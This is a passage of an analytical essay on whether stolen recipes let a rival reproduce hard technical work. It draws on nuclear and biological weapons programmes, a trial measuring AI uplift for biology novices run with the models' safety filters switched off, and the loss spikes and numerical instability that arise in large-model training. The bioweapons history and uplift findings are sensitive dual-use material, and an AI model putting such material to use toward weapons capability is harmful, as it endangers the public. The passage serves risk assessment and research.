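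This result is evidence against the idea that design always takes a decade of apprenticeship. The most likely explanation is that designing a basic weapon takes far less judgement than designing a highly refined one. The three physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research that the wartime scientists lacked.

But they never had to build anything. Their report assumed the existence of factories, laboratories and a supply of plutonium, for which it gave a typical construction cost of $60 million and an operating staff of several hundred. Its detailed drawings were reportedly good enough for a machine shop to work from, but no machine shop tried to use them. The experiment therefore left out the work that had caused most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have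 done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

### Fogbank

A country can also have trouble repeating its own work. In the 1980s, the United States made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its submarine-launched W76 warhead. It needed more when it began to refurbish the warheads. By then, auditors found, the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, according to a passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported in 2009 that engineers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee had tried for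 several years to duplicate the material without success.

The obstacle was entirely in production. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the extra cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. The first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008 instead of September 2007. The agency had been making the material successfully since that spring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

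People disagreed about how much of this to blame on lost knowledge. The agency's spokesman denied that it had lost crucial skills, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to treating the delay as proof that expertise had eroded. GAO's findings suggest that missing know-how created a risk of delay, which the agency had a chance to contain. The agency knew in advance that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities, and had a sensible plan for dealing with this. But it opened the new plant about a year late, did not use a pilot plant as intended, and was slow to develop a substitute material. GAO thought better management might have avoided the delay.

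Fogbank is also an imperfect test of what documents can do, because there were so few. A thief with a complete archive would have more to work from than the agency did. Yet the solution suggests that even the original staff might have been unable to explain what was wrong. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular website that should be read with some caution, modern cleaning methods had removed a substance that produced a necessary impurity, and the original makers had not known that it mattered. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which points to a Los Alamos article on the episode, also identifies an impurity as the key. If this is right, the impurity was like the laser builders' short wire, and the trouble began when engineers improved a step that had seemed safe to change.

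## What biological weapons programmes and biotechnology show

A shortage of plutonium or enriched uranium can explain almost any delay in a nuclear programme, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from missing know-how. Biological weapons should be a clearer test, because the equipment has civilian uses and much of the science is public. If documents and equipment were enough, states that wanted these weapons should have made them quickly and cheaply.

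Most did not, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that the reasons lay largely in how programmes organised and managed their people. She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same name, based partly on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. The book compares five programmes:

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result, by her account |
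|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion (estimate) | Several working weapons, but little from two decades of work on engineered agents |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

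Whether these programmes failed depends on what they were for. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, mostly accept its argument, but one of them, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objects that it never defines success. South Africa's programme did its main job, which was to equip assassins for the government. The Soviet programme disappointed its generals, yet the anthrax accidentally released from its Sverdlovsk plant in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. A programme can fall well short of its specification and still produce something very dangerous, and a rival's AI model could likewise be worse than the original and still be worth having.

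### Moving production to another site

After the accident, the Soviet programme moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The same state ran both sites, so it could send staff from one to help the other and didn't have to steal anything, which should have made the transfer easy. But the transfer crossed an organisational boundary. Raymond Zilinskas, an arms-control specialist, lists Sverdlovsk among the Ministry of Defense's facilities and Stepnogorsk under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

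According to a passage Hymans quotes from the book, large-scale testing of the anthrax weapon began only in the late 1980s, most of a decade after the accident. Missing know-how delayed the programme by at most that long, and probably by much less, since it also had to build and equip the new plant. Philip Egert, another reviewer, says that American and Soviet transfers between sites led to long delays, repeated failures and extra costs, but he gives no figures.

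Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, reached a similar conclusion in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*. She uses a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan to argue that a militarily useful weapon takes more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Some of the necessary skill lay in the experience of the people who had worked on the weapon. *Bioweapons proliferation*, another paper on scientists from a Kazakh facility, cautions that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are too undeveloped to measure how great a threat these scientists pose.

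Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives several reasons why written protocols worked badly at a new site. Scientists changed procedures as they worked and did not always record the changes, because they were busy or didn't realise the changes mattered. Materials differed between suppliers and even between seasons, so the same person could fail to repeat an experiment elsewhere. Production also became harder at larger volumes, and each increase could require a new version of the protocol.

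Only some of this applies to AI training. Software teams normally use tools that record every change to the code, but scaling up can cause trouble in training too, as it did for Marin. A rival that keeps to the original scale avoids some of that risk.

Civilian laboratories also struggle to repeat each other's work. Vogel interviewed specialists in synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living things, and found that even experienced ones often had trouble replicating results in their own fields, according to NC State University. Scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to confirm 53 prominent cancer studies before building on them and succeeded with six, or 11%, as Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported in *Nature* in 2012.

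Egert cites their article to support the view that published papers are a poor guide to whether others can repeat the work. The article is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than the figure suggests. When Amgen's scientists could not reproduce a result, they tried to contact its authors, and in some cases repeated the experiment under the authors' direction. If the experiment still failed with their help, the more likely explanation is that the result was wrong or very fragile. Someone who steals the recipe for a working AI model does not have this problem, because the model's performance shows that the recipe worked at least once.

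As with the laser, published articles also contain much less detail than an internal archive. Egert describes an influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, and was published as an eight-page article.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult best known for releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Philipp Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls this the most extensive such programme by a non-state group yet discovered. The cult had money, laboratories and the published literature, but its biological weapons did not work. The fullest account, *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), draws on interviews with key insiders. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that some of them were in prison awaiting execution.

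Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained the contrast between the cult's chemical and biological results when he presented the first edition of the report. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas with chemical weapons "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). So the cult, with the same leader and money, did much better in the field where written instructions go further. The comparison isn't perfect, since different people did the chemical and biological work, but it is a good reason not to treat all recipes alike.

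Aum had so many other problems that its failure is weak evidence of how well capable people could work from documents. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes its biological staff as novices, with a general education in the subject but no practical expertise. Its leaders chose people for loyalty, demanded results on unrealistic schedules and punished failure, so staff faked data. The cult also lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually wondered whether American warnings that these weapons were easy to make had been a trick to waste terrorists' time.

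Unlike Aum, the rival considered here has competent engineers. The case still shows that money and literature are a poor substitute for them. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not deter the cult, and a rival with a large budget may be just as persistent.

### Secrecy inside a programme

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account is as much about organisation as about individual skill. She argues that each specialist in a large project knows only part of the work, so the staff have to combine what they know. They do this best when they work close together, move between departments, talk informally and trust each other enough to admit mistakes.

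To keep a programme secret, managers divide the work into compartments, put them in different places and tell people only what they need for their own part. After the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it had to hide a programme spread over great distances. The authorities chose not to connect its institutes directly, so that no one would know too much. This caused a series of problems in scaling up production, because the people who had developed a process could not easily talk to the people who had to run it. Soviet, Iraqi and Aum staff also reported false results to avoid punishment, which left their colleagues working from incorrect records.

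Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments could exploit this weakness. If the people running a suspect programme fear inspectors or informers, they may split it into smaller compartments and so slow its progress.

Some of the evidence fits other explanations equally well. The American programme suffered from low priority and poor coordination, so openness alone was evidently not enough. Hymans asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its structure was as bad as the book says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists hide from Moscow. Iraq's programme was too small for scientists to hide from the regime, which replaved many of its professional scientists with party loyalists. Nobody can say how much delay secrecy caused, because there are so few programmes to compare and each had several faults.

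A rival with a stolen recipe would face a milder version of the problem. Training a model is legal, so the rival would only have to hide where the recipe came from. To do that, it might let only a few engineers read the documents. The people running the cluster might then not know why a setting mattered, and someone who noticed an odd loss curve could not compare it with the original logs. Restricting access would make the documents less useful, especially a full archive, which is valuable because many people can look things up in it. A rival that doesn't fear discovery could avoid this by giving everyone access.

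### Can a newcomer buy the skill?

Many biologists and security analysts think that technology is steadily removing the need for this kind of skill, a trend analysts call "de-skilling". A laboratory can now buy a kit for a procedure that once took careful preparation, pay a company to carry out a difficult step, or use a machine for repetitive work. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) disputes the idea of de-skilling but describes the fear behind it, which is that people outside professional laboratories may become able to do what only specialists could do before, as synthetic DNA gets cheaper and more information goes online.

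Jay Keasling, who directed an American research centre for synthetic biology, said its aim was to "make biology easier to engineer". Analysts who reported his remarks described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", as quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014). A background paper by the staff of the treaty on biological weapons made a similar point: kits were making the work easier for less skilled people, and online communities were helping tacit knowledge to spread.

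Marris and colleagues think supporters hold this view in large part because they would like it to be true. They examined six influential policy reports, and none contained the term "tacit knowledge". They suggest that scientists who promote the field have reason to play down craft skill, because its importance undercuts their claim to have turned biology into engineering, and that people who manage security risks also have a reason, because the threat looks larger if craft skill matters less. These motives may explain why the reports left out tacit knowledge, but they are not evidence about whether the technology works.

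Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues more directly in reply that machines rarely automate a whole task and sometimes go wrong, so users need enough expertise to notice and correct the errors. New tools also create problems that take new skills to solve. She has extended this argument to AI, according to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches.

Both sides can be right about different steps. As with particle accelerators, suppliers can build in the skills that many customers need, but users still have to handle unusual steps and fit the steps together. The balance shifts over time. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes AI tools as components of increasingly automated biological work. For someone training an AI model, the nearest equivalents of kits are rented clusters and free training software, which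 already contain solutions to many problems that earlier engineers had to work out.

Other critics think analysts have always overrated the tacit barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue this through examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND. In an earlier version, from June 2025, they write that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that building a biological weapon requires skills that can be learned only through practice and are hard to put into words. One example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. In conversations with three AI models from 2024, they also found that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. From such cases they identify what makes a technical project succeed and argue that a language model can explain it in words.

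The Norwegian case shows that a lone amateur can learn a difficult practical skill without a teacher. But it comes from chemistry, where Danzig thought a recipe would help most. It was also chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. The conversations show that the models could supply good instructions, but not whether a beginner could follow them in the lab.

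### A randomised trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

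The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and no training except in safety. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

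The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters.

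Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though this analysis deserves less weight because it wasn't planned in advance.

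The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They were much too optimistic, as were outside experts and forecasters. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial was too small, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and simplified some tasks. They warn that the result is not an estimate of the worst that current AI could do, since models and people's skill in using them were both improving.

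Participants did not get everything they could from the models. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching than by reading. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. These errors were in explicit information, so a correct set of documents would have fixed them.

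The internet group's results are the most relevant to tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the group managed it within eight weeks with no teacher and no AI model, using videos, free materials and as many attempts as they wanted. Far fewer could do all three core tasks, and nobody had to combine them into one continuous project, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers much of the difficulty.

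## Loss spikes and numerical instability

Engineers training a full-size model can rarely start over, as beginners in the biology trial could after ruining a culture, so they watch closely for sudden rises in the loss. Many of these spikes pass on their own, but some turn into divergence, where the loss stays high until someone intervenes. Engineers have found remedies for the best-known causes. A rival with a stolen recipe may not have to find those remedies itself, provided they still work on its own run.

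### How training becomes unstable

Large language models pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To decide how much token i should draw on an earlier token j, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other and gets a score called an attention logit:

z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here d is the length of each list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

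w_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_m exp(z_im)

Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. Softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The gradient that training uses to adjust these weights scales with w(1 − w), which is about 0.20 for either weight w. If every query and key triples in size, the scores grow ninefold to 18 and 9, and the weights become 0.9999 and 0.0001. The value of w(1 − w) falls to about 0.00012, roughly 1,600 times smaller. The softmax has saturated, which means that nearly all the weight is on one token and the gradient is too weak to shift it if that token is the wrong one.

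Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this failure in small models by using a very high learning rate. The logits grew because the queries and keys got larger, as in the example, not because they pointed in more similar directions. Every run whose largest logit passed 10,000 diverged.

The usual remedy is QK-norm, which rescales each query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. In one common version, the model divides each list by its root mean square:

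q̂ = q / √(mean of q²)

Tripling the queries then has no effect, because the division cancels the increase. With lists of 128 numbers, no logit can exceed √128, or about 11.3, unless the model learns an extra scale factor. Wortsman and colleagues credit the technique to researchers who encountered the problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters, and they found that it worked equally well in small language models.

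A similar drift can occur at the end of the network, where the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score y_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(y_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(y_j)

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop all the scores from drifting together. Engineers can prevent this with z-loss, a small penalty that is lowest when Z equals one:

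total loss = ordinary loss + 0.0001 × (log Z)²

Marin's engineers left z-loss out of their 8-billion-parameter run to keep things simple. Late in the project, they ran a side experiment with a lower learning rate, and the training loss slowly rose. They reset the optimizer and removed weight decay, the slight shrinking of weights at each step, but neither helped. A second attempt with a gentler schedule had the same problem. They didn't find out what was wrong until they recorded the sizes of many parts of the network and saw that the output layer was growing out of control. Adding z-loss fixed it. They made z-loss their default, and it takes up one line in the configuration of their next large model.

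The optimizer can also cause trouble. AdamW's basic update, before the learning rate and weight decay, is

update = v / (√u + ε)

where v and u are the running averages of a parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At each step the optimizer refreshes u from the new gradient g:

new u = β₂ × old u + (1 − β₂) × g²

If β₂ is close to one, u changes slowly and can be out of date. If a parameter's gradient has long been about 0.01 and suddenly jumps to 1, then with β₂ at 0.999 and the usual setting for v, the next update is 3.3 times its normal size. With β₂ at 0.95, u adjusts faster and the update is half its normal size. Wortsman and colleagues cite several studies in which lowering β₂ stopped loss spikes, which fits this explanation. They also describe a broader theory, in which the loss surface gets steeper during training until the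 usual step is too big.

Even Adam's ε, which defaults to 10⁻⁸, can matter, because gradients tend to shrink as models grow. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a very high learning rate, the gradients shrank to about the size of ε, which made the updates too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge.

### Short numbers and routers

All these calculations involve rounding, because chips work faster and need less memory when they store numbers in fewer bits. The common formats make different compromises between range and precision:

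| Format | Bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 16 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (a common version) | 8 | 448 | 0.125 |

In FP16, a value above 65,504 overflows to infinity and a very small gradient becomes zero. Engineers who use it therefore multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor. BF16 avoids most overflow but is less precise. Near 1,000, it can represent only every fourth whole number, so if the output scores drift that far, rounding can erase differences between them.

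Teams that use 8-bit numbers have to choose where they are safe. *Motif 3* describes using them for most of the model's calculations, while keeping the master copy of the weights, the main gradients, the optimizer's running averages and the router's scores in 32 bits.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the router chooses only a few of them to process each token. Motif 3's router chooses eight of 384. Experts that are chosen more often get more training, which can improve them and lead the router to choose them even more, while others hardly learn. One remedy is to add an adjustable bonus, b_i, to each expert's score, s_i. The router picks the eight experts with the largest s_i + b_i, and the software raises the bonus of experts that are chosen too rarely. Motif's engineers combined such bonuses with a different scoring function, penalties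 for uneven use, random noise that faded out during training, and penalty strengths that varied by layer. Some teams also apply z-loss to the router's scores.

### OPT-175B and PaLM

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large run, made before these remedies were standard. A team at Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 chips, largely following GPT-3's published settings. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The engineers replaced over 100 machines. After each manual stop, they followed a laborious but mostly routine procedure of running diagnostic tests, removing the faulty machines and resuming from the last checkpoint.

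Divergences required more judgement. The engineers usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They looked for a checkpoint where the loss scale, the factor that protects small FP16 gradients, was still at least 1, and after which the final layer's outputs shrank instead of growing without limit. They also lowered the limit for gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size, from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer, but training soon stopped making progress, so they went back to AdamW. Resetting the loss scale rescued only some of the runs.

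The planned learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then fell smoothly, but the engineers also made a series of unplanned changes during training. Meta released the logbook, which records when they happened. The engineers were responding to events in their own run, and someone repeating it would probably have problems at different points, so the logbook is more useful as a set of worked examples than as a schedule to copy.

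Google's engineers had a similar experience with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the same year. The loss spiked about 20 times, although they were clipping gradients. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. Training on the same batches from a different checkpoint caused no spike, so the spikes seem to have come from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the weights, rather than from bad text alone. Another team could use this procedure, which can be written in one sentence, but a list of PaLM's skipped batches would be almost useless to them because their weights would differ.

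Bad data can cause divergence in other circumstances. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models of up to 5.2 billion parameters. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, which determine such things as the starting weights. None of the runs on clean text diverged. With noise, larger models diverged more often, and depth made more difference than width. One 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of its tokens were noise. These rates probably don't apply to a modern run, because the models did not have QK-norm and the noise was artificial. In the experiments on model size, it was drawn from five tokens.

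In the study, two of four runs of one model diverged, even though all four had the same settings and the same share of noise. A rival whose first attempt diverges may therefore have been unlucky rather than ignorant, and the original team might sometimes fail to repeat its own success. The warning signs also depended on the cause. Runs that diverged because of a high learning rate had attention logits above about 4,000, but noise could cause divergence at about 1,800. An engineer who used the higher figure as a rule of thumb could miss divergence caused by noise.

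### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

In the best-documented recent case, Marin's engineers left QK-norm out of their 32-billion-parameter model because their 8-billion-parameter recipe, which didn't use it, seemed safe. The 8-billion model had trained with very few spikes, and according to Marin's informal account, trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters were "buttery smooth". The engineers kept most of the 8-billion recipe but used much larger batches.

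For about 70,000 steps the loss fell roughly as the team expected, but it spiked much more often than at 8 billion parameters. It recovered quickly each time, and the model was well ahead of the smaller one for the same compute. When the team shared the loss curve, some outsiders said the run was already doomed, and others were less sure. Some people the team trusted said privately that things were probably fine, which matched the team's own experience.

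The engineers took precautions anyway. The size of the gradient was usually about 0.2, and a much larger value often came just before a spike, so at step 56,400 they lowered the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2. The spikes continued. The optimizer's updates jumped even earlier than the gradients did, so at about step 72,200 the engineers began to scale down any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. They also set the software to skip such updates altogether. According to Marin's retrospective, these measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them. The engineers also accidentally turned off the limit on updates for a few thousand steps before step 80,000, which may have made the spikes worse.

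At around 80,000 steps, after 2.68 trillion tokens, the loss spiked and did not return to its old level. The rise was small, but everyone had told the engineers that this was a bad sign. In the second phase, they tried to save the run without changing the architecture. They first skipped the step that caused the problem, which did not work. They then rebuilt the optimizer's records from the last good checkpoint so that the limit on updates would use valid statistics. This kept the gradients stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back. Finally, they replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, without fully retuning its settings. That looked promising until the loss began to climb. They thought Muon might have needed more tuning, so its failure doesn't rule out that changing the optimizer could have worked.

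In the third phase the engineers went back to the checkpoint at step 80,000 and added QK-norm. They kept the existing weights and the optimizer's running averages, and raised the learning rate again from a low value over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because the attention layers had to adapt. It caught up within about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to the informal account. The spikes disappeared, and the phase ran for another 80,000 steps and 2.68 trillion tokens. (The final phase had problems of its own, which came from the data.)

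The rescue took little compute. By Marin's rough count, the failed repairs used about 20 billion tokens. Recovery took another 10 billion, bringing the total to about half a percent of the 6.4 trillion tokens used to train the finished model. This doesn't include the engineers' time, or what they would have lost if QK-norm had also failed.

QK-norm had been in print for at least two years, and the engineers knew it was a good idea, but they did not think this run needed it. Their experience misled them, since they had seen three other sizes train smoothly without it. They may have been partly right. They point out that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, so better settings might also have prevented the spikes. A rival who copied the final configuration would have avoided the spikes without knowing about them, whereas one who hired these engineers before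 the run would have acquired their mistaken confidence along with their skill.

### Kimi K2 and a borrowed remedy

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company unconnected with the K2 Team. Moonshot's engineers chose the Muon optimizer, which treats each weight matrix as a whole and spreads the update more evenly across its possible directions. They had found that models learned more from the same number of tokens with Muon than with AdamW, but that their attention logits were also more likely to explode. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the logits quickly passed 1,000.

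They could not use QK-norm. To save memory, their design stores keys in a compressed form and never fully reconstructs them when the model is in use, so there is nothing for QK-norm to rescale. Another known remedy, which caps the logits directly, does not stop the underlying queries and keys from growing. The engineers instead invented QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce them. After each update, the software finds the largest logit, S, in each attention head, which is one of many units that compute attention in parallel. It then calculates

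γ = min(1, 100 / S)

and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ. (It treats the parts that encode word position slightly differently.) If a head's largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25, so the software halves both sets of weights and brings the logit back to 100. Most heads never needed this. The team called the combination of Muon and QK-Clip "MuonClip", and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. The largest logits stayed at the cap early in the run and settled below it after about 30% of the steps.

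This is a large improvement over OPT-175B, which was trained three years earlier. It is not yet the norm, since the K2 Team's flagship needed 40 rollbacks a year later.

Motif's engineers copied QK-Clip into a model with a different attention design, and at first it went wrong. In Motif 3, five query heads share each key head. When *Motif 3*'s developers divided the shrinking equally between queries and keys, as in Kimi K2, the shared keys shrank faster than training could restore them, and drifted towards zero. The developers' explanation is that the gradients from the different query heads partly cancel out, so a shared key recovers more slowly than a query. With G query heads sharing a key, they gave the key a smaller part of the correction:

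r = 1 / (1 + √G)

They multiplied the key weights by γ^r and the query weights by γ^(1−r), so the logit still shrank by the full factor γ. For five heads, r is about 0.31. They also had to change a second borrowed component, which could double the output of each layer. The repeated doubling produced extremely large values in such a deep network, so they gradually reduced the maximum multiplier from two to one during pretraining.

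Motif's engineers solved the QK-Clip problem in preliminary experiments, before the full run. A published formula and some trials were enough, and they report no help from the formula's inventors. But they had to understand the formula well enough to see why it failed. A rival that adds a few published ideas to its own model should expect this kind of problem, which copying an entire recipe would avoid.

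### When two programs disagree about the same model

Reinforcement learning has its own form of instability. Most teams use one program, the inference engine, to generate the model's attempts at a task quickly, and another, the training engine, to adjust the weights. Both load the same weights, but they carry out the arithmetic differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token:

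δ = log p(training engine) − log p(inference engine)

Common methods limit how far each update can move the model by tracking the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the training engine calculates both probabilities, the ratio starts at one even when the inference engine, which chose the token, gave it a different probability. The limit therefore can't correct the initial disagreement between the two engines.

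*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested how much a mismatch between the training and inference engines matters by building an inference engine that matched the training engine exactly. It compared this engine with vLLM, a widely used inference engine, in two training runs of a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs. With vLLM, the model's average reward in training rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With the matched engine, it kept rising, to 0.753.

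In another of their experiments, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the statistics that engineers usually check for such trouble stayed almost flat. An engineer could see that the model was getting worse but could not tell why from those statistics.

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, traced one source of the disagreement. They first varied whether each engine ran in compiled mode, which merges several operations into one for speed. Training was stable when both engines used compiled mode and when neither did, but it collapsed when only one did. Merged operations keep their intermediate results in 32 bits, while separate operations round each result to BF16. If f and g are two successive operations and R means rounding, one engine computes the first of these and the other computes the second:

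R(g(R(f(x)))) and R(g(f(x)))

Rounding at different points in a calculation can change the result. For example, doubling 2.4 and then rounding to a whole number gives 5, but rounding first gives 4.

Ke and colleagues then tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and all four collapsed with the default software. Keeping 32-bit intermediate results in the part of the training code that handles word position was enough to prevent this, and it slowed the training computation by at most about 2%. In one model this change reduced the measured disagreement by only 3%, so the size of the disagreement is a poor guide to whether a run will collapse. The models all came from one family and trained on mathematics, and larger systems may behave differently.

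Other researchers have proposed different remedies. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, whose wide range suits pretraining but whose rounding errors build up as a model generates text, and reports that switching to FP16 almost eliminates the problem. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists methods that give less weight to unreliable tokens, and one for mixture-of-experts models that reuses in training the experts chosen during inference. A rival could try several of these without knowing the original team's solution, but it would have to recognise the problem. It could copy every setting and still create a mismatch by using different chips or a newer inference engine. A note in the archive to check whether the two engines' outputs match might save it weeks.

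### Can small runs give warning?

Engineers want to find such problems before starting a full-size run. In the study of small models, Wortsman and colleagues measured how the largest attention logit grew with model size, fitted a curve, and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK-norm would be unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. The model diverged when they trained it. They found the problem with ε similarly, by noticing that gradients were approaching its default value as models grew.

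Other teams have also used small runs successfully. Kimi's engineers saw the exploding logits in their 53-billion-parameter trial. Meta's engineers left some text datasets out of OPT's training data, partly because those datasets had caused gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

These methods work best when engineers know which quantity to measure. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, whereas Marin had sudden spikes. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) is an essay by a practitioner who calls much of it "vibes". It warns that problems with the size of a network's internal values tend to get worse with scale, and that engineers often understand these problems better in practice than in theory.

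Marin's trials at 22 and 70 billion parameters ran smoothly, but a trial can reveal only problems that start before it ends, and Marin's most serious trouble began after more than 2 trillion tokens. To rule out such late failures, a rival would need trials nearly as long as the real run, which would use up much of the compute that the recipe was supposed to save.

Marin's later project, Delphi, tested whether the engineers could predict a large run's loss from smaller runs. They trained a series of models with compute budgets starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, worked out how the loss fell as the budget grew, and extended the trend to 10²³ operations. They published their forecast before the largest run, a model with 25 billion parameters. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which used 300 times less compute than the run, according to Marin's description of the model.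 In a second test, on a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, the team forecast a loss of 2.252 and the actual loss was lower, according to Marin team member Percy Liang in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026).

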